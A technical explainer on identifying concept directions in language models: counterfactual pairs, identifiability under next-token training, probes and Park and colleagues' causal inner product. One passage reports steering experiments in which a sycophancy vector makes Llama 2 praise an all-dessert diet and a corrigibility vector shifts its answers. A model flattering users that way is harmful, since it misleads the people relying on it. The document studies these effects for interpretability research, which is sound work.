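# Identifying concept directions in language models from counterfactual pairs

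## Concept directions, counterfactual pairs and identifiability

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that represents one concept, such as whether a text is about a man or a woman, or whether it is in English or French. Researchers look for these vectors to detect what information a model has encoded about a text and to change what it generates next. They usually find one by taking two texts that differ in the concept and subtracting the model's internal representation of one from that of the other.

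*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses the pair "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". At each layer and each position in the text, the model computes a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation. The two sentences are identical after the first word, but their activations at the last word still differ because the model carries information forward from the pronoun. Subtracting the "he" activation from the "she" activation should cancel everything the sentences share and leave only the difference in gender.

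The difference could also contain something that changed along with the pronoun. For example, England's queens reigned in particular centuries, so changing the pronoun also slightly shifts the likely date of the text. Even a difference that contained only the intended change might be one of many vectors that fit the evidence equally well.

### How a model scores the next token

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, each layer adding its own contribution to what it receives. The vector that comes out of the last layer at the last position is the context representation, written $z(x)$ for a text $x$. The model also stores one output vector for each token $y$ in its vocabulary, the token vector $u(y)$. To score a token, it takes the dot product of the two: it multiplies them entry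 by entry and adds up the results. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(z(x)\cdot u(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(z(x)\cdot u(y')\big)}$$

If "queen" scores 3 after some text and "king" scores 1, then "queen" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Only the gap between the scores matters for that ratio, and the gap has a simple form:

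$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = z(x)\cdot\big(u(\text{queen}) - u(\text{king})\big)$$

We can look for a gender direction among the token vectors, where $u(\text{queen}) - u(\text{king})$ is an obvious candidate, or among the context representations, which include the he/she pair. These are separate spaces, and a vector from one need not mean anything in the other.

### Concepts as columns of a matrix

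All of this subtraction makes sense only if concepts sit in the model in a fairly simple way. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that they do: that a model's representation is a linear function of the concepts in the text. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, write it as

$$z = Ac$$

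where $z$ is the representation, $c$ is the list of concept values behind the text, and $A$ is a matrix with one column per concept. With just two concepts, gender $g$ and language $l$, this is $z = g\,a_g + l\,a_l$. Move $g$ from 0 to 1 and the representation moves by exactly $a_g$, whatever the language happens to be. The column $a_g$ is the concept direction for gender.

The representations of two texts with concept values $c$ and $\tilde c$ differ by $\tilde z - z = A(\tilde c - c)$, where the list $\tilde c - c$ is the concept shift. If the he/she pair is clean, its concept shift is zero everywhere except at gender, so its representations differ by a multiple of $a_g$.

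Taking differences also removes any concept that stays the same within every pair. This helps because there are presumably far more concepts than numbers in $z$, so in general we can't solve $z = Ac$ for $c$. As Joshi and colleagues point out, once we take differences, it is enough for the columns of $A$ for the concepts that do vary to be linearly independent, which is a much weaker requirement in a space with thousands of dimensions.

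"Linear" has also had looser meanings, and Park and colleagues distinguish three. It can mean that woman minus man is parallel to queen minus king, that a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to the model's vectors) can read off the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept and nothing else. Meeting one of these definitions doesn't guarantee meeting the others. If French texts in the training sample are mostly about men, a probe for gender may rely partly on language, because language helps predict gender in that sample. The probe's vector then mixes gender and language, even though the model may represent them separately.

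### Counterfactual pairs, contrastive pairs and steering

A counterfactual pair is two words or texts that differ in one concept and agree in everything else. Single-word pairs are easy to list, such as king and queen, or roi and reine in French. These four words also show that gender and language are causally separable, which means each can vary independently of the other. The concepts English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, because we cannot switch an English word to both languages at once.

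Counterfactual pairs are harder to construct from whole texts. Park and colleagues require a pair of texts to change the model's probabilities for the target concept but not for any concept causally separable from it, and they concede that such prompts are difficult to find in practice. People mostly use contrastive pairs, which are two prompts written to differ in a target concept, whether or not they also differ in other ways.

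The standard recipe for steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations, starts from pairs of this kind. An early version in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) needs only one pair of opposed prompts, love and hate for instance, and subtracts one activation from the other. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over hundreds of pairs in order to reduce noise. With $h(x)$ for the activation at a chosen layer and position, and $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ for the two sides of pair $i$, the mean difference is

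$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big)$$

While the model generates text, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at the same layer. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the direction. When used this way, $v$ is called a steering vector. It is normally added at a middle layer, and the remaining layers process the changed $h$ before the softmax, so the softmax formula does not give the vector's effect directly.

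The method often works. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 calls it a great idea if a sycophancy vector is added, and says it cannot recommend the diet if the vector is subtracted. On held-out multiple-choice questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept being changed), the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. On the same kind of test for sycophancy, the score fell in both directions, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted.

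Each pair consists of a multiple-choice question followed by the answer letter "A" in one prompt and "B" in the other, so the prompts differ by a single token. That token determines both which behaviour the answer expresses and which letter it is. Panickssery and colleagues saw both differences in the activations, which always separated by letter but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. A contrastive pair is therefore not necessarily a counterfactual one, even when its prompts differ by only one token. If the letters are not balanced across the pairs, the average difference in activations still includes some of the effect of the letter.

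### What it means for data to fix a direction

A quantity is identifiable if the available data determine it, up to a stated set of harmless changes. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) gives the classic example of a model that is not identifiable. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many measurements $x$ by a few hidden factors $f$. The model is $x = Bf$ plus noise, where the factors follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating the factors by any amount and rotating $B$ to compensate leaves the distribution of $x$ unchanged. Collecting more samples would not determine the rotation, because every rotated version predicts the samples equally well.

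Two grades of identifiability matter for concept directions. The weaker is identifiability up to a linear map: take any two solutions that fit the data, and some invertible matrix turns one into the other. That sounds reassuring, and in one sense it is, because no information has gone missing. But go back to gender $g$ and language $l$, and suppose a method returns these two coordinates instead:

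$$\hat c_1 = g + l, \qquad \hat c_2 = g - l$$

Gender can still be recovered as half the sum of the two coordinates. The method also reconstructs the representation correctly if it pairs these coordinates with the directions $(a_g + a_l)/2$ and $(a_g - a_l)/2$. But steering with the first direction pushes the text halfway towards female and halfway towards French, because the direction mixes the two concepts.

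The stronger grade is identifiability up to permutation and scaling, where any two solutions contain the same concepts, possibly in a different order and at different scales. A method with this guarantee might return $(3l, -2g)$. The order and scales are arbitrary, but each coordinate is one concept, and steering along it changes only that concept. The guarantee also doesn't determine the sign of a concept direction, so somebody has to check a labelled pair to learn whether the direction points towards "she" or towards "he".

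Under either grade, the coordinates may still mean nothing to a person. Moran and Aragam mention principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in a dataset. Its factors are well defined but often have no clear interpretation.

### Causal representation learning

Causal representation learning addresses these questions for neural networks. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) defines it as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations. An example is recovering the joint angles of a robot arm from camera pixels. The hidden variables, which for text are the concepts, produce the observations through some unknown process. Researchers study what assumptions about that process, or what data, would let them recover the variables. The variables count as causal because one can imagine intervening on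 them, for example by moving one joint and leaving the rest alone.

Unlabelled observations are not enough in general to identify the factors that generated them. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the generating process can be any function. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that two or more independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every old one, while the distribution stays the same. A learner that sees only the observations cannot tell the mixed factors from the real ones without further assumptions about the data and the model. Pairs help because they show which coordinates change together. If two texts share a language and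 differ in gender, only one of the true coordinates $(g, l)$ changes, whereas both of the mixed coordinates $(g + l,\ g - l)$ do. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that if each pair of observations shares some factors, then knowing how many factors changed, without knowing which, is enough to recover all of them up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. The theorem requires a smooth, invertible process and independent, continuous factors. For every factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two randomly drawn pairs.

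Concepts in real text are rarely independent. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) allows the factors to cause one another, and recovers both the factors and the causal graph from observations before and after an unknown random intervention. This requires that each intervention target at most one factor, and that every factor be targeted by some intervention.

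These theorems concern a network that learns its representation from the pairs, whereas a language model has already learned its representation. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, the problem is easier because the unknown map from concepts to representation is a matrix rather than an arbitrary function, though the pairs are still needed to identify that matrix.

### Training, pairs and behaviour

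Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often support one kind of claim with evidence for another, for example by showing that a concept can be read from a model's activations and concluding that it can be controlled there. Concept directions raise three questions that should be kept separate.

Training scores a model on its next-token probabilities, which depend on its vectors only through dot products between context representations and token vectors. Park and colleagues note that one can apply any invertible matrix to all the token vectors without changing any probability, by compensating for it in the context representations. Two models with identical predictions can therefore represent the same concepts along different directions.

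The model is given and anyone can compute its activations, so identifiability here depends on whether this particular set of pairs singles out one column of $A$. If sentiment and topic change together in every pair, the pairs cannot separate their directions, however good the model is.

If adding a vector moves a model's answers in the intended direction, that is evidence about what the vector does on those prompts, but it can mislead about what the vector represents. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters while keeping the vectors fixed. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, steering still moved the scores towards the old letters, by 3.00 on their log-probability scale, while the shift towards the intended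 meaning was −0.33. Averaged across four models, the shift towards the old letters was the larger one under all five reassignments. On a different dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the shift towards the intended meaning was larger. The two shifts are the same number under the original lettering, so the usual steering score cannot distinguish these cases.

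## What next-token training fixes about a model's representations

Because training scores only next-token probabilities, two models with identical predictions can represent the same text with different vectors. Before asking whether pairs of texts identify a unique concept direction, we need to know which features of the vectors the probabilities determine.

### Changing the vectors without changing the predictions

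Take any invertible matrix $S$ of the right size. Multiply every token vector by $S$, and multiply every context representation by the inverse transpose of $S$, written $S^{-\top}$. The score of token $y$ after text $x$ becomes

$$\big(S^{-\top}z(x)\big)\cdot\big(S\,u(y)\big) = z(x)^\top S^{-1}S\,u(y) = z(x)\cdot u(y)$$

The scores stay the same, so the probabilities do too. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, points out that whitening is a change of this kind. Whitening transforms the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and it leaves the predictions unchanged if the token vectors are adjusted to match.

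A second, smaller freedom is that the same vector can be added to every token vector without changing the model's predictions. This shifts all the scores after a given text by the same amount, which the softmax cancels, so only differences between token vectors can carry meaning.

We can see what the matrix $S$ does in a model with two dimensions and four tokens. Let the context representation be $(\ln 3, 0)$ and let $S$ have rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$.

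| Token | Vector before | Vector after | Score, before and after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1/8 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | ln 3 | 3/8 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1/8 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | ln 3 | 3/8 |

The inverse transpose of $S$ has rows $(1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, so it moves the context representation to $(\ln 3, -\ln 3)$. The new score for "reine" is $2\ln 3 - \ln 3 = \ln 3$, as before. The odds of "queen" against "king" stay at 3 to 1.

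The two gender differences, queen minus king and reine minus roi, both equal $(1,0)$ before and after the change, so they stay parallel. The language difference, roi minus king, moves from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$. A common way to compare two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between gender and language rises from 0 to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

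The cosine of 0.71 depends on the 1 in the top right corner of $S$. Replacing that 1 with $t$ makes the cosine $t/\sqrt{1+t^2}$, which can take any value strictly between −1 and 1. In the old model, moving a context representation along $(1,0)$ raises the odds of the feminine words, and moving it along $(0,1)$ raises the odds of the French ones. With the original $S$, $S^{-\top}$ turns these directions into $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, whose cosine is about −0.71. So in the new model, the gender and language directions have a positive cosine among the token vectors and a negative one among the context representations, but the model still predicts exactly what the old one did.

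### Why nothing else can change

Perhaps there are stranger changes, such as bending the space, that also preserve every probability. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that there are none, provided that the model satisfies a diversity condition. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, state the condition as follows: the context representations of a $d$-dimensional model must span all $d$ dimensions, and so must the differences between its token vectors. (A set of vectors spans a space if we can build every vector in the space by adding up multiples of vectors in the set.)

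Now take two models with the same vocabulary, the same dimension and the same next-token probabilities, and suppose that the first satisfies the condition. Write $\tilde z$ and $\tilde u$ for the second model's vectors, and fix any token $y_0$ as a reference. Then there is an invertible matrix $S$ such that, for every text $x$ and token $y$,

$$\tilde z(x) = S^{-\top}z(x), \qquad \tilde u(y)-\tilde u(y_0) = S\,\big(u(y)-u(y_0)\big)$$

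The two models are identifiable up to a linear map. Roeder and colleagues stated the second equation for the token vectors themselves, but in general it holds only for differences between them, because adding the same vector to every token vector leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

The proof is short. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so by the log-odds formula in the previous section

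$$z(x)\cdot\big(u(y)-u(y_0)\big) = \tilde z(x)\cdot\big(\tilde u(y)-\tilde u(y_0)\big)$$

By the diversity condition, we can pick $d$ tokens whose differences from $y_0$ are linearly independent in the first model. We make those differences the columns of a matrix $G$, and the second model's differences for the same tokens the columns of $\tilde G$. The $d$ equations then become $G^\top z(x) = \tilde G^\top \tilde z(x)$. Since $G$ has an inverse, $z(x) = S^\top\tilde z(x)$, with $S = \tilde G G^{-1}$. The same $S$ works for every text, because we built it from token vectors alone.

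The vectors $z(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions and are all outputs of $S^\top$, so $S^\top$ has full rank and $S$ is invertible. Substituting $z(x) = S^\top\tilde z(x)$ into the log-odds equation then gives the result for token vectors.

We can apply this to the small example, with "king" as the reference and "queen" and "roi" as the two other tokens. $G$ is the identity matrix, and $\tilde G$ has columns $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which is the $S$ we started from. The example needs a second context to satisfy the condition, because a single vector can't span a plane. A context at $(0, \ln 3)$ would work, and there each French word would be three times as likely as its English counterpart.

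*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) notes that the condition requires more tokens than dimensions, and language models usually have far more. But having enough tokens doesn't guarantee that the differences between their vectors point in enough directions. Roeder and colleagues call the assumption mild because randomly initialised vectors satisfy it with probability one. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) treats it as a condition on the model more than on the data, so we need to measure whether a particular trained model meets it.

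Roeder and colleagues also compared the four sizes of GPT-2. They fed about 2,000 sentences to each model and reduced the activations to their leading principal components. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which searches for the linear maps that make two sets of vectors as correlated as possible. A mean correlation of 1 indicates that one set is a linear transformation of the other. Averaged over pairs of models, the last layers were much more strongly correlated than three earlier layers were. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the last layer. But the test is indirect, because the theorem assumes that the models have equal widths and make identical predictions, and the four GPT-2 models differ in both.

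### When part of the space does no work

Marconato and colleagues removed both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. In their example of what can happen without diversity, three tokens have the vectors $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. All the differences between these vectors lie along the second axis, so the first coordinate of a context representation adds the same amount to all three scores, and the softmax cancels it. They then add a cosine wave to that coordinate. The predictions stay the same, but no matrix turns the old representations into the new ones.

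A probe might still find a concept in that first coordinate. The finding would be true of that model, but another model that makes the same predictions could have nothing there.

To isolate the part of the space that matters, let $\mathcal F$ be the span of the context representations and $\mathcal G$ the span of the token-vector differences. Projecting every vector in $\mathcal G$ onto $\mathcal F$ gives a subspace $\mathcal M$, and projecting every vector in $\mathcal F$ onto $\mathcal G$ gives a subspace $\mathcal N$. These two subspaces always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity of the model. With $P$ for orthogonal projection onto a subspace, they show that

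$$z(x)\cdot\big(u(y)-u(y_0)\big) = P_{\mathcal M}z(x)\cdot P_{\mathcal N}\big(u(y)-u(y_0)\big)$$

so the rest of each vector has no effect on the predictions. Suppose, for example, that all context representations have the form $(a,b,0)$ and all token-vector differences the form $(c,0,e)$. Their dot product is $ac$. The model has three dimensions and each set of vectors spans two of them, but the effective complexity is only 1.

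We can also get the effective complexity from the predictions alone. It is the rank (the number of linearly independent rows) of a table with a row for every text and a column for every token, where each entry is the token's log-odds against $y_0$ given the text.

Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and there are matrices $R$ and $S$ such that, for every text and token,

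$$P_{\tilde{\mathcal M}}\tilde z(x) = R\,P_{\mathcal M}z(x), \qquad P_{\tilde{\mathcal N}}\big(\tilde u(y)-\tilde u(y_0)\big) = S\,P_{\mathcal N}\big(u(y)-u(y_0)\big)$$

Here $R$ must map $\mathcal M$ invertibly onto $\tilde{\mathcal M}$, and $S$ must map $\mathcal N$ invertibly onto $\tilde{\mathcal N}$. The definition also requires $R^\top S = P_{\mathcal M}P_{\mathcal N}$, which keeps the dot products equal. By Theorem 5 of Marconato and colleagues, two models with the same vocabulary have the same next-token distribution if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent, even if their widths differ. If the widths are equal and the diversity condition holds, each subspace is the whole space, $R$ is $S^{-\top}$, and this reduces to the earlier result.

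A three-dimensional model can therefore make exactly the same predictions as a two-dimensional one, but only if one of its three dimensions is unused. If two models both satisfy the diversity condition and make the same predictions, they must have the same width.

### Linear properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

So far, "linear" has described how two models are related, whereas the linear representation hypothesis is about linearity inside one model. If $z = Ac$ in one model and the diversity condition holds, then $\tilde z = S^{-\top}Ac$ in any other model of the same width with the same predictions. The other model therefore also represents the concepts linearly, but with the columns of $S^{-\top}A$ instead of those of $A$.

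This argument refers to a list of concepts $c$ that nobody observes. Marconato and colleagues avoid that by defining linearity through questions put to the model. Take a text $s$ such as "All roads lead to Rome", and follow it with the query $q$, "Is the text written in English?" The model linearly represents the query on a subspace $\Gamma$ if there are a matrix $B$ and a vector $b$ such that, for every text $s$,

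$$P_\Gamma\, z(sq) = P_\Gamma\big(B z(s) + b\big)$$

where $sq$ is the text followed by the query. They call this property relational linearity. For a yes-or-no question, let $w = u(\text{yes}) - u(\text{no})$ and let $\Gamma$ be the line through $w$. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid sq)}{P(\text{no}\mid sq)} = w\cdot z(sq) = (B^\top w)\cdot z(s) + w\cdot b$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the text alone, with direction $B^\top w$. It gives the model's answer to the question before the question is asked.

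By Theorem 14 of Marconato and colleagues, a second model with the same predictions also represents the query linearly, on a corresponding subspace of its own, if $\Gamma$ lies inside $\mathcal N$ and $B^\top w$ lies inside $\mathcal M$ for every $w$ in $\Gamma$. The same holds for linear probing, which follows from relational linearity.

The two conditions keep the property inside the part of the space that affects predictions. Equivalent models differ there only by an invertible linear map, so a property that is linear in one is also linear in the other. A probe direction with a component outside $\mathcal M$ would pick up coordinates that can be distorted in an equivalent model, like the one with the cosine wave. Under the diversity condition, both requirements hold automatically, and the second model's probe direction is $S B^\top w$, a different vector that gives the same reading on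 every text.

So if one model with a given distribution has the property under these conditions, every model with that distribution has it. The theorem doesn't explain why language models represent so many things linearly, a question Marconato and colleagues leave open.

Parallel differences are less robust. Within $\mathcal N$, queen minus king is parallel to reine minus roi exactly when there is a nonzero constant $\beta$ such that, for every text $x$,

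$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \beta\,\log\frac{P(\text{reine}\mid x)}{P(\text{roi}\mid x)}$$

This equation involves only predictions, so it holds either for all models with the same predictions or for none of them. Two differences are therefore parallel within $\mathcal N$ in one model if and only if the corresponding differences are parallel within $\tilde{\mathcal N}$ in the other (Theorem 15).

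This guarantee does not hold outside $\mathcal N$. If we add a third coordinate to the four-token model and set it to zero in every context representation, the third coordinates of the token vectors can be anything without affecting the predictions. For example, both gender differences could be $(1,0,0)$, or the English one could be $(1,0,5)$ and the French one $(1,0,-5)$. The cosine between the two differences is 1 in the first case and about −0.92 in the second.

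In practice, researchers see parallel differences in the full space, for instance in plots of the leading principal components. Marconato and colleagues find this surprising, because large components outside $\mathcal N$ would dominate such plots. They offer two possible explanations. These models may satisfy the diversity condition, in which case all equivalent models of the same width share the parallelism in full. Or something about the architecture or the training algorithm may keep those components small. Their theorems don't show which explanation is correct.

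### Comparing models with equal predictions

If two models have equal predictions and equal width, and the diversity condition holds, we can compare any property of their representations that stays the same for every choice of $S$. These properties include whether two differences are parallel, the ratio of their lengths if they are, and how differences add. For example, if the sum of the gender difference and the language difference takes us from "king" to "reine" in one model, it does so in the other.

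Dot products between the two spaces also stay the same. Adding a vector $a$ to a context representation changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by $a\cdot(u(\text{queen})-u(\text{king}))$. In the second model, the corresponding vector is $S^{-\top}a$, and adding it has the same effect. Without the diversity condition, we can make the same comparisons after projecting context representations onto $\mathcal M$ and token-vector differences onto $\mathcal N$.

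Next-token training doesn't fix lengths or angles within either of the two spaces, including the cosine between two concept directions. In the four-token model, the cosine between gender and language is 0.71 in one version and 0 in the other, yet both versions make the same predictions. The cosine is therefore poor evidence of whether a model represents two concepts as related or separate. Raw angles could be meaningful if training favours some coordinate systems over others, but showing that would require evidence beyond the model's predictions.

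One can avoid this problem by using a measure that $S$ does not affect. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) requires any measure of dissimilarity between two models' representations to be zero if the models are linearly equivalent. The mean canonical correlation meets the same standard, because it is 1 for such models. For angles inside a single model, Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with what they call the causal inner product. To reuse a direction from one model in another, one can estimate $S$ from the two sets of token vectors, as in the proof, and convert the direction first.

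These results assume that the predictions are exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues note that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two distributions, while their representations are far from linearly related. The results also cover only the last layer. At the middle layers, where steering usually happens, even a nonlinear change to the activations could leave every prediction intact if the later layers could undo it.

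## How counterfactual pairs define a concept direction

A language model has two spaces in which a concept might have a direction, and next-token training does not determine the angles between directions. Park and colleagues use counterfactual pairs to define a direction in each space. They then choose an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, that converts one kind of direction into the other.

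### Concepts as hidden variables

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a hidden variable $W$ that depends on the context and influences the next word $Y$. For example, after "He is the", gender is probably male, which makes "king" more likely than "queen". The variable takes the values 0 and 1, and their order, written male⇒female, gives the concept's direction a sign.

$Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ are the words we would get by setting $W$ to 0 or 1 and holding everything else fixed. For male⇒female, the pair could be (man, woman) or (king, queen). Park and colleagues assume that we can tell the concept's value from the word alone, so a list of word pairs is enough to specify a concept.

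For a second concept $Z$, $Y(w,z)$ denotes the word with both values set. Two concepts are causally separable if this word exists for every combination of $w$ and $z$. The combinations only need to be possible, not common, so gender and language would still be separable if nearly all French texts were about men.

### The direction among token vectors

A vector $\bar u_W$ is the token-side direction of $W$ if, for every counterfactual pair,

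$$u(Y(1)) - u(Y(0)) = \alpha\,\bar u_W \quad\text{with } \alpha > 0$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ can vary from pair to pair, but the direction can't. Theorem 2.2 of Park and colleagues connects this vector to the model's predictions. For any context representation $z$, we start from the log-odds formula given earlier and substitute the definition:

$$\log\frac{P(Y(1)\mid z)}{P(Y(0)\mid z)} = z\cdot\big(u(Y(1)) - u(Y(0))\big)$$
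$$= \alpha\, z\cdot\bar u_W$$

So a single vector gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a multiplier specific to that pair. If a model gives "queen" a higher probability than "king" after some text, it must also give "reine" a higher probability than "roi" there.

If the token-side direction exists, it is unique up to positive scaling, because a single pair is enough to fix it. With only one pair, whatever vector separates the two words would satisfy the definition. The substantive claim is that the direction exists, which requires the differences for all pairs to be parallel. In a trained model they are only approximately parallel, so Park and colleagues estimate the direction by averaging them.

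### Why a probe can absorb a correlated concept

The token-side direction is a linear probe (Theorem 2.2), but a probe fitted to a sample of texts may also pick up a correlated concept. Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional context representation tracks how feminine a text is and the second how French it is. Texts about women scatter around $(1, -\tfrac12)$ and texts about men around $(-1, \tfrac12)$, so the French texts are disproportionately about men. If the scatter is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the best linear probe for gender has weights equal to the difference between the two averages, $(2,-1)$.

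This probe counts French as evidence that a text is about a man, which is sensible when the evidence about gender is noisy. But in the original four-token model, queen minus king is $(1,0)$ regardless of which texts we sample, because we calculate it from the token vectors alone.

The same problem can arise without noise. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) considers a probe that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under certain conditions on the correlation, this probe gives weight to the correlated feature even when the concept's own features classify every example correctly on their own. High accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a mixed direction, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that accurate probes often rely heavily on spurious correlations.

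Word pairs avoid this problem only if the concept is the only thing that differs consistently between the words in each pair. If we paired "king" with "reine" and "man" with "femme", the average difference would reflect language as well as gender, just as the probe did.

### The direction among context representations

The second definition concerns pairs of context representations, $z_0$ and $z_1$, that satisfy two conditions:

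$$P(W=1\mid z_1) > P(W=1\mid z_0), \qquad P(Z\mid W, z_1) = P(Z\mid W, z_0)$$

The second condition must hold for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$. For example, if $W$ is gender and $Z$ is language, moving from $z_0$ to $z_1$ makes a feminine word more likely, but for a given gender the odds of French against English stay the same. A vector $\bar z_W$ is the context-side direction of $W$ if $z_1 - z_0$ is a positive multiple of it for every pair $(z_0, z_1)$ that meets both conditions.

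By Theorem 2.2, the language odds stay the same only if the change in $z$ is at right angles to the token-side direction for language. The two kinds of direction must therefore satisfy

$$\bar z_W\cdot\bar u_W > 0, \qquad \bar z_W\cdot\bar u_Z = 0$$

Each concept separable from $W$ contributes one equation of the second type. If a $d$-dimensional model has $d-1$ such concepts, and their token-side directions together with $\bar u_W$ form a basis of the space, the equations leave only one possible direction for $\bar z_W$. The context-side direction for gender therefore depends on the token-side directions of other concepts as well as gender's own token-side direction.

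We can check this in the altered four-token model of the previous section, where the token-side directions are $(1,0)$ for gender and $(1,1)$ for language. The context-side direction for gender must be perpendicular to $(1,1)$ and have a positive dot product with $(1,0)$, so it is $(1,-1)$. Steering with the token-side direction $(1,0)$ instead would raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but also those of "roi" against "king" by the same amount.

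Theorem 2.5 states what the correct direction does. Add $c\,\bar z_W$ to a context representation $z$, and consider two words that differ only in $Z$:

$$\log\frac{P(Y(w,1)\mid z + c\,\bar z_W)}{P(Y(w,0)\mid z + c\,\bar z_W)} = \alpha\,(z + c\,\bar z_W)\cdot\bar u_Z = \alpha\, z\cdot\bar u_Z$$

The term with $c$ vanishes, so the odds between these two words don't change. For two words that differ only in $W$, the same calculation leaves a term $\alpha c\,\bar z_W\cdot\bar u_W$, which grows with $c$. Adding the vector therefore changes the odds within pairs that differ only in the target concept, but not within pairs that differ only in a separable concept.

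### From word pairs to steering directions

A causal inner product lets us compute $\bar z_W$ from $\bar u_W$. This is useful because sentence pairs that meet the context-side conditions are hard to find, whereas word pairs are easy to list. The inner product has the form $\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top M b$, where $M$ is a symmetric, positive definite matrix, and it must be zero for the token-side directions of any two causally separable concepts.

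If such an $M$ exists, then $M\bar u_W$ has dot product zero with $\bar u_Z$ and a positive dot product with $\bar u_W$. If there are enough separable concepts to form a basis, these conditions determine $\bar z_W$ up to scaling, so $\bar z_W = M\bar u_W$ up to scaling (Theorem 3.2).

A $d$-dimensional space can contain at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. If a model represents more than $d$ concepts that are all separable from one another, no inner product can make all their directions orthogonal, so the definition can hold only approximately.

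To find $M$, Park and colleagues assume that, for separable $W$ and $Z$, $\bar z_W\cdot u$ and $\bar z_Z\cdot u$ are independent when $u$ is the vector of a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The proof needs only that they are uncorrelated. For example, learning that a random word is French should give little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies to a list in which each word counts once, and the two concepts may well be correlated in running text.

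Now take $d$ mutually separable concepts whose token-side directions form a basis, scale each direction to length 1 under $M$, and make them the columns of a matrix $G$. Orthogonality gives $G^\top M G = I$, so $M^{-1} = GG^\top$. The context-side directions are the columns of $MG$, which equals $G^{-\top}$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, the assumption makes $G^{-1}\Sigma G^{-\top}$ diagonal. Calling this diagonal matrix $D^{-1}$, we get

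$$\Sigma = G D^{-1} G^\top, \qquad M^{-1} = G G^\top$$

The assumption doesn't determine the $d$ entries of $D$. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them and set $D = I$, which gives $M = \Sigma^{-1}$ and

$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top\Sigma^{-1}b, \qquad \bar z_W = \Sigma^{-1}\bar u_W$$

For any $D$, multiplying the token-side direction of one of the $d$ concepts in $G$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the right context-side direction, up to scaling. However, the choice of $D$ affects the angles between other concepts.

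This inner product is also unaffected by the matrix $S$ that next-token training leaves free, because $\Sigma$ becomes $S\Sigma S^\top$ and the changes cancel. In the altered four-token model,

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

This sends gender, $(1,0)$, to $(4,-4)$, which is the direction we found above. The inner product of gender and language is 0, as it was before the change.

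The example works because each combination of gender and language has exactly one token. If we add two more tokens to the original four-token model at the position of "roi", as if the vocabulary had extra masculine French words, French and female become negatively correlated across the vocabulary, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ maps gender to a multiple of $(4,1)$. Steering with that vector raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king", but it also raises the log-odds of French against English by a quarter as much. This happens only because the assumption about the vocabulary fails, since the concepts are as separable as before.

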